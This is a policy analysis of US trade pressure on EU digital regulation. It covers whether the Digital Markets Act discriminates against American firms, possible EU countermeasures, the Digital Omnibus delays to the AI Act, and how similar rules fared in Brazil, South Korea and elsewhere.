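ITIF argues that the DMA discriminates against American companies, and it points first to which companies and services are covered. Five of the seven gatekeepers are American: Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft. The other two are China's ByteDance and the Dutch-based travel site Booking.com. American companies also run 21 of the 23 covered services.

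ITIF argues that the EU intended this result. Andreas Schwab, the German member who steered the law through the European Parliament, said it should focus on "the top five" companies and not include a European one merely to "appease the U.S." His committee also proposed higher thresholds, which ITIF says would have exempted most European competitors.

The Commission replies that the criteria are neutral because they depend on a company's size and its role in the EU market, wherever it has its headquarters. Ribera and Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, made this argument to Congress in March 2025. The Commission's designation of Booking.com in May 2024, once it met the criteria, supports their case.

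The Commission has also exempted some American services from the DMA. A company that meets the thresholds can argue that its service is not an important gateway between businesses and customers. Apple won this argument for iMessage, Microsoft for its Bing search engine and Edge browser, and X for its social network. These exemptions weaken ITIF's objection that the DMA catches companies for being large, whether or not they dominate a market. But each company has to make the case for its own exemption.

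The history of the thresholds gives ITIF some support. The Commission first proposed €6.5 billion in turnover or €65 billion in market value, Schwab's committee wanted €8 billion or €80 billion, and the final law set the thresholds between the two. France similarly changed the threshold of its digital tax, and that change was USTR's best evidence in that case. But USTR could name Carrefour as a company that France's change had spared. ITIF would need to name a European company that runs a comparable platform and escaped the DMA because the EU raised the thresholds.

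ITIF names Spotify and SAP as European companies that may dominate their markets, but neither is a good example. SAP's market value is well above the DMA's €75 billion threshold, but it probably avoids gatekeeper designation because it sells software to businesses and doesn't reach enough users. Music streaming, Spotify's main business, is not on the DMA's list of core platform services. A better argument for ITIF might be that the EU left streaming off the list to protect Spotify, which would resemble USTR's complaint that France had exempted digital content services such as Deezer. But that argument would need evidence of why the EU chose the services it did.

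Legislators' remarks would carry less weight under WTO law. In a 1997 dispute over the distribution of bananas, the WTO's Appellate Body ruled that a measure's aim does not decide whether it breaks the equal-treatment rules for services. At this stage, a panel would therefore give little weight to Schwab's remarks or the Commission's good intentions, and would ask whether the DMA gives European companies a competitive advantage over similar American ones. The answer would depend on what "similar" means. The EU can treat a platform with 45 million users differently if it has a power over other businesses that smaller platforms lack.

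USTR decides for itself whether a practice is discriminatory, and in the French tax case it relied heavily on politicians' remarks. If it opens a case against the DMA, it would therefore quite likely find the law discriminatory, even though the argument might fail before a neutral panel.

The argument would be weaker against the DSA. The law's strictest duties also apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, but those services include the German fashion retailer Zalando and several Chinese shopping sites. The main American complaint about the DSA is that it restricts speech, which is not a claim of unequal treatment.

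### Whether "unreasonable" is enough

USTR does not need to prove that the DMA is discriminatory if it can call it "unreasonable". In November 2026, USTR announced that the manufacturing practices of 14 economies were unreasonable and burdened US commerce. The announcement included no finding of discrimination. 冯 quotes the trade consultant Yan Guangpu, who expects that the United States could label EU platform regulation "unreasonable or discriminatory", as it did with the digital taxes. Yan thinks Section 301 is becoming a general economic weapon.

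Showing a burden would be easy. ITIF cites industry estimates that complying with the DMA costs each of the five American gatekeepers about $200 million a year, or $1 billion in total. Even a much lower figure would probably be enough. ITIF's larger numbers are less convincing. One study it cites puts the five companies' direct losses at $8.2 billion to $18.1 billion a year, but also estimates that slower growth could cost them $500 billion to $800 billion in 2030 alone. The second estimate is at least 27 times the first and depends on guesses about how fast the companies would have grown without the DMA.

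It would be harder to explain why the Digital Markets Act (DMA) is unfair. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF) objects that the DMA bans certain conduct without proof of harm and does not let companies argue that the conduct helps competition. ITIF also says that Apple must let other companies' devices work with its products free of charge and so cannot recover the cost.

However, American judges have imposed some similar duties. In October 2024, after a jury found that Google held an illegal app-store monopoly, a federal judge in California ordered it to let developers tell customers about cheaper offers outside Google Play. The Commission fined Google over much the same conduct in 2026. USTR could answer that the American order followed a trial, whereas the DMA imposes the duty in advance. That difference is real, but it supports only a complaint about procedure,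 and USTR would find it awkward to call the duty itself unreasonable. The American order might not stop USTR from retaliating, but it would matter in talks with the EU or if importers challenged the tariffs in court.

### How the EU could respond

The Anti-Coercion Instrument, an EU regulation that took effect in December 2023, applies when another country uses or threatens trade or investment measures to make the EU change a policy. Trump's July 24 post fits this description closely, because he threatened a tariff and said the EU's fines would be reversed.

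The process is slow. The Commission normally has up to four months to examine a case, and the member states then have about two months to decide whether it is coercion. That decision needs the support of at least 15 of the 27 countries, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. The EU must also try to negotiate. If that fails, it can impose tariffs, restrict services and investment, exclude companies from public contracts or limit intellectual property rights.

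The United States has the most to lose in services. ITIF reports that American companies sold the EU more than $191 billion of services deliverable online in 2022, with a US surplus of $104 billion. But Europe relies on American companies for about 90% of its cloud infrastructure, so broad restrictions would also hurt European businesses. EU countries that export a lot to the United States would have another reason to vote against them.

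The EU could also respond by suspending the trade deal, which would bring back its tariffs on American industrial goods. Removing those tariffs was its main concession. The European Parliament approved the deal about a month before Trump's July threat, according to Argus Media's *US levels new tariff threat against EU* (2026). Gaveas reported in *Κομισιόν προς ΗΠΑ* (2026) that Parliament had secured safeguard clauses in case the United States broke its commitments, including the 15% ceiling.

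The Commission was more cautious in November, when USTR proposed the overcapacity tariff. According to NewsIreland.EU's *US threatens EU with new tariffs* (2026), the Commission said it expected the United States to keep new and existing duties combined within the "all-inclusive" 15% ceiling. It threatened no countermeasures and said it would keep looking for more products on which to cut tariffs.

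The ceiling also limits the tariffs the United States can impose over the DMA without breaking the deal. If the overcapacity tariff already brings EU goods to 15%, any further tariff over digital rules would exceed the limit. The ceiling covers only goods, so fees on European services would not breach it. The United States could therefore carry out USTR's threat against companies such as SAP and Mistral without triggering a safeguard tied to the ceiling, although the EU could still use the Anti-Coercion Instrument.

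## What happened to AI rules under US trade pressure, 2025–2026

The EU's AI Act, which is separate from the DMA and the DSA, entered into force in August 2024. It bans a few uses of AI, such as social scoring, and sets strict duties for "high-risk" uses such as hiring and policing. Companies must also tell people when they are dealing with a chatbot. The Act also has rules for general-purpose AI models, the large models behind products such as ChatGPT and Gemini. A voluntary code of practice shows the developers of these models how to comply.

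### US objections to the AI Act

In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry. In the following weeks, the US Mission to the EU wrote to the Commission and several European governments to oppose the EU's code of practice as drafted, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Administration Pressures Europe to Ditch AI Rulebook* (2025). MLex's *How the US government wants to rewrite EU's code of practice* described a démarche (a formal diplomatic request) asking the Commission to pause the AI Act or at least address its flaws.

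USTR also lists the Act in its annual report on foreign trade barriers. The 2024 edition, under President Biden, had left out the DMA and the EU's data protection law. The 2025 edition restored such laws and included the AI Act, according to *Comments to USTR on the National Trade Estimate Report* by Public Citizen, an American consumer group that opposes listing them. St. Louis (2026), in *Trump's Updated "Special Book"*, found that the 2026 edition kept the AI Act and added AI policies from five other jurisdictions. Most of those entries concerned efforts to build local AI industries, such as Japan's subsidies and South Korea's procurement rules, rather than laws like the AI Act.

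No known Section 301 threat had named the AI Act by early December 2026. The White House named the DMA and the DSA in 2025, as did the members of Congress who asked for an investigation in July 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules*). Other threats referred only to "digital" rules, fines or directives. At a hearing in April 2026, Representative Ben Cline gave Greer a list of EU measures he considered discriminatory. The list included a planned law on cloud computing and AI development, but not the AI Act.

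Greer's general view could still lead him to oppose AI rules. Earlier in the same hearing, in an answer about South Korea, he said he wanted Congress, not foreign governments, to set the rules for American technology companies, according to IELP Blog's *Jamieson Greer on Not Getting Fooled by Discriminatory EU Tech Regulations*. When Cline listed EU measures, Greer replied that USTR was making an inventory of such laws and that he would have to hire staff for every Section 301 case. The staff shortage may help explain why USTR concentrated on the DMA.

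Discrimination would be harder to show for the AI Act than for the DMA. In *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation*, written for ITIF, Nagrath (2026) argues that American companies bear most of the burden because they supply most of the AI that Europeans use. The strictest rules for general-purpose models apply above a threshold of training computation. Seven of the 12 developers that have probably crossed it are American, a smaller share than under the DMA, where five of the seven gatekeepers are American. The threshold is also based on the model itself, which makes it harder to argue that the EU wrote the criteria to target particular companies.

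Nagrath's complaint about fines is stronger. The EU bases them on a company's worldwide turnover, even if AI is a small part of its business. The 7% maximum she cites applies to banned uses, while the limit for general-purpose models is 3%. For Microsoft, with revenue of $281.7 billion in fiscal 2025, 3% would be about $8.5 billion, or roughly two-thirds of its projected annual AI revenue of $13 billion. But the same formula would apply to a diversified European company. Nagrath asks for simpler rules and closer cooperation rather than tariffs.

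### The DMA orders on AI assistants and search data

American officials objected much more strongly to two decisions about AI that the Commission made under the DMA. On July 16, 2026, a week before it fined Google, the Commission told the company how to meet duties that already applied to Android and Google Search.

The Android decision concerns AI assistants that compete with Google's Gemini. The European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026) explains that these assistants had only restricted access to important phone functions. Under the decision, users will be able to start a rival assistant by voice, as they can with "Hey Google", and have it act inside other apps, for example to book a taxi or suggest a reply to a message. BTW Media reports that the decision also covers AI models that run on the phone itself, and that Google must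 make most of the changes in Android 18 by August 1, 2027.

The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* counts 11 Android features that Google must open. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026), which counts the features differently, reports that 12 of the 13 in the April draft survived, but that developers need a certificate to use five of them. Google will run the certification scheme, so it keeps some control. The Commission loosened the draft after months of American complaints, but it had also asked companies and the public for comments, so it is hard to tell how much of the change was a concession to Washington.

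The second decision requires Google to start sharing anonymized search data in January 2027, including what people search for and which results they click. AI chatbots that offer search are eligible to receive the data. Their developers could use it to learn which pages answer a question well. Google can learn this from far more users than any rival can. Google must share the same data it uses to improve its own search engine, apart from what anonymization removes. It can charge a price set by a formula, and it may check whether a recipient poses a serious security or privacy risk.

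Greer called the two decisions "de facto forced technology transfer" and alleged intellectual property theft and risks to users' privacy. The Commission answers that only Google can collect search data at this scale, that rivals need it to compete, and that privacy experts helped to design the anonymization. "Technology transfer" is a loose description, because Google has to open functions and sell data but doesn't have to hand over Gemini or the software that ranks its search results. Still, the data is valuable, and Google did not choose to sell it. Greer's claim that the decisions impose "unreasonable financial penalties" is wrong, because this type of DMA proceeding does not allow fines. Google could be fined only in a separate case, if it failed to comply.

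In September 2025, after Google lost a monopoly case brought by the US government, a federal judge in Washington also ordered it to give qualified competitors some of its search index and user data. As with the app-store rules, the order would make it harder for USTR to call a duty to share search data unfair in itself.

The orders may also help more American companies than they hurt. Nagrath reports that American chatbots receive more than 95% of European chatbot traffic, so the rivals best placed to use the new access probably include OpenAI and other American developers. Tariffs imposed in response to the orders would favor one American company over several others.

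### What the EU changed in the AI Act

In July 2025 a European Commission spokesman said, "There is no stop the clock," according to Lewis Silkin's *AI Regulation Update* (2025). Four months later the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital laws. The European Parliament approved the AI changes in June 2026, and member states gave final approval later that month, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

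| Part of the AI Act | Original start | Commission proposal, November 2025 | Law adopted in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed high-risk uses, such as hiring and policing | August 2, 2026 | Once standards are ready, by December 2, 2027 at the latest | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2, 2027 | Once standards are ready, by August 2, 2028 at the latest | August 2, 2028 |
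| Telling people they are dealing with a chatbot | August 2, 2026 | No change | No change |
| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2, 2025 | No change | No change |
| Commission powers to enforce those duties | August 2, 2026 | No change | No change |
| Ban on apps that make fake nude images of people | None | None | Added |

The EU delayed its AI rules much more than it cut them. According to Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, the duties on risk management, data quality and human oversight still apply to the listed high-risk uses. ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation* notes that smaller organizations received simpler obligations. The Commission wanted to drop a registration duty for companies that decide their own system is not high-risk, but Parliament and the member states kept it. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo, who considers the high-risk rules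 excessive, was disappointed and called the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026).

### Whether US pressure caused the delay

American pressure explains these changes poorly. The US letters of spring 2025 were mainly about the code of practice for general-purpose models. Fortune (2025) reported that in March some of the lawmakers who had shaped the Act feared the Commission would weaken its AI rules under pressure from the Trump administration and American companies. The pressure may have affected the code's wording, but the Commission published the code in July 2025, and the duties for these models began on schedule in August. *EU AI Act Enforcement Puts American Tech Companies on Notice* (Hackney) reported that the Commission gained its powers to enforce these duties a year later.

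The EU instead delayed the AI Act's high-risk rules, as many Europeans had wanted. France, Germany and Italy had worried about competitiveness while the Act was still a draft, according to RANE's *The Fate of the EU's Ambitious AI Act* (2025). In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister, published an influential report attributing part of Europe's economic weakness to heavy regulation. A year later he called for a pause in the high-risk rules. In July 2025 more than 40 heads of European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. France and Germany backed a one-year delay the day before the Commission proposed its own.

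Companies needed technical standards to know how to meet the high-risk duties, but most of the standards were still drafts in October 2025. Many member states had not yet named an enforcement body either, according to MLex's *AI Act's enforcement is behind schedule, European Digital SME Alliance says* (2025). The Commission first tied the new dates to the standards' completion because the standards were late, which suggests that it was not acting mainly to satisfy Washington.

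The United States probably had some influence on the delay. DLA Piper's *The European Commission considers pause on AI Act entry into application* cited the US letter and the practical delays as reasons to expect more pressure for a pause. In November 2025 an EU official told the Financial Times that Brussels had been "engaging" with the Trump administration on changes to the Act. The delay also helps American companies that sell high-risk systems. But the European reasons were probably enough to cause the delay on their own.

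US officials threatened tariffs over the DMA by name, so if those threats had driven EU policy, the DMA should have changed more than the AI Act. Instead, the Commission kept issuing fines, and in November 2025 it began investigating whether Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services should fall under the DMA. The European Commission's *Annual report on the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026) lists the importance of cloud computing to AI as one reason for the investigation.

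The EU weakened its supply-chain law much more. This law makes large companies check their suppliers for environmental harm and human rights abuses. The EU raised the threshold for EU companies from 1,000 employees to 5,000 and removed the requirement for climate plans. The United States had pressed for changes, and in the August 2025 joint statement the EU promised that the law would not unduly restrict transatlantic trade. But the Commission had proposed its first cuts six months earlier, and the leaders of France and Germany wanted to abolish the law. The United States was still asking for more in August 2026, according to Gulf Times' *US raises pressure on EU to 'deliver' on non-tariff trade commitments* (2026).

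US pressure seems to have worked best where European businesses and governments wanted the same changes, such as relief from the supply-chain law and more time before the high-risk AI rules apply. The Digital Markets Act has more support among European businesses because app developers and smaller platforms benefit from it.

### Governments that might copy EU rules

Brazil is the closest case to a direct test of Section 301 against digital regulation outside Europe. USTR opened an investigation in July 2025 covering digital trade and electronic payments, along with intellectual property, ethanol, corruption, tariffs and deforestation. Among other digital issues, USTR objected to Brazilian orders that social media companies remove political posts.

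The case did not stop Brazil from proposing new platform rules. Two months after it opened, President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva signed a law on children's online safety and sent Congress a bill on competition in digital markets. According to St. Louis, USTR's 2026 report still listed the competition rules as a proposal. The case may have slowed them, but a divided Congress could also have done so.

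Brazil's Senate passed an AI bill in December 2024 and sent it to the lower house. Like the EU's AI Act, the bill sorts systems by risk. American business groups opposed part of it through the annual US review of foreign trade barriers. The National Foreign Trade Council's *2026 National Trade Estimate (NTE) Comments* (2025) objected to the bill's planned copyright limits on AI training.

USTR took action against Brazil in July 2026. *Comments Regarding Foreign Trade Barriers to U.S. Exports for 2027 Reporting* (2026), from C4IP, a group that campaigns for stronger intellectual property rights, praised USTR's finding that slow patent examination and weak enforcement against counterfeits were actionable. The comments do not establish that USTR reached a similar finding on platform rules. The case covered so many subjects that a Brazilian concession would be hard to trace to any one of them.

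The effect of US pressure is easier to see in South Korea, where the ruling party slowed its work on bills to regulate large online platforms during tariff talks in 2025. In a joint fact sheet that November, South Korea promised that its digital rules, including platform regulation, would not discriminate against American companies. Cline complained in April 2026 that one of the bills set thresholds that would exempt Chinese platforms such as Temu. Greer replied that the Korean government had so far chosen to negotiate, but that USTR would act if Korea applied such laws in a discriminatory way.

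In January 2026, two American investors in Coupang, an online retailer listed in New York that does most of its business in South Korea, petitioned USTR for a Section 301 investigation. They argued that the Korean government had treated the company unfairly after a large data breach. In April, after the 45-day deadline for a decision, Greer still described Section 301 as something he could use against South Korea, which suggests that the petition had not led to an investigation.

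South Korea's AI Basic Act still took effect in January 2026. It requires labels for AI-generated content and imposes extra duties for "high-impact" uses. Parliament had passed it before Trump returned to office, and fines are capped at 30 million won (about $20,000) and begin only after a grace period of at least a year. American companies therefore had much less reason to fight it than to fight the platform bills.

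The United States has also written limits on digital rules into trade agreements. By spring 2026 it had signed "agreements on reciprocal trade" with nine partners, including Argentina, Indonesia, Malaysia and Taiwan, and announced outlines with nine more, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Impact of Reciprocal Trade Agreements Examined in Annual Trade Barrier Report* (2026). In its agreement, Malaysia promised not to impose digital services taxes that discriminate against American companies or make American social media and cloud companies pay into a domestic fund. It also accepted limits on requiring companies to hand over technology or source code, which could hinder a regulator that wanted to inspect an AI system.

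These clauses leave room for an AI law that applies equally to everyone, but how much depends on what counts as discrimination. The IELP Blog asks whether Greer would object to any rule that affects American companies more than others, or only to rules designed to favor local companies. Because American companies lead the AI market, the broader definition would cover almost any serious AI law.

In February 2025 the Guardian reported that British ministers had delayed an AI bill partly to stay close to the Trump administration. The report is some of the best evidence that US pressure has discouraged AI regulation, although the case involved no Section 301 threat. By contrast, Vietnam, which depends heavily on exports to the United States, passed a risk-based AI law in December 2025, less than two months after announcing the outline of its own trade agreement.

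### Whether companies apply the AI Act worldwide

In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, published in 2022 when the AI Act was still a draft, Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung expected parts of the act to spread beyond the EU through both company practice and foreign law. They thought large American technology companies that sold high-risk systems were the most likely to comply worldwide.

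Their forecast depended partly on Bradford's condition that a company cannot easily sell different versions of its product in different markets. A rule that only requires an on-screen notice does not meet that condition, but a rule on training data may, because a separate version for other markets could require training a second model.

Nobody can yet test the forecast for high-risk systems, because the delay gives companies until December 2027 to meet those duties. The early evidence comes from general-purpose models, which the Commission's 2021 draft did not specifically cover. Much of what the Act requires for these models, such as a copyright policy for training data and safety tests on the most powerful ones, is work that developers do before release, so a developer that sells the same model everywhere has little reason to do it twice.

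American developers mostly cooperated. In May 2025 an EU official told Euronews that American companies were "very proactive" in the talks on the code and had not pulled back under Trump. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed it, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Signing does not prove that a company follows the code outside Europe, but OpenAI had a reason to want one standard. According to The EU AI Act Newsletter, it asked California to treat developers that had signed the EU code as complying with the state's requirements. The following month California adopted a law that, like the code, requires large developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risks.

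ELF's *Is There Still a Brussels Effect for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) uses the EU's data protection law as the main example of a rule that spread. Many multinational companies extended their European privacy practices to other countries, and many governments passed similar laws. The AI Act has not yet had an effect on that scale, and companies can respond to it in ways other than applying its rules worldwide. Meta's license for its Llama 4 models, released in April 2025, withheld rights to the models from individuals and companies based in the EU, although they could still use products that others built with the models.
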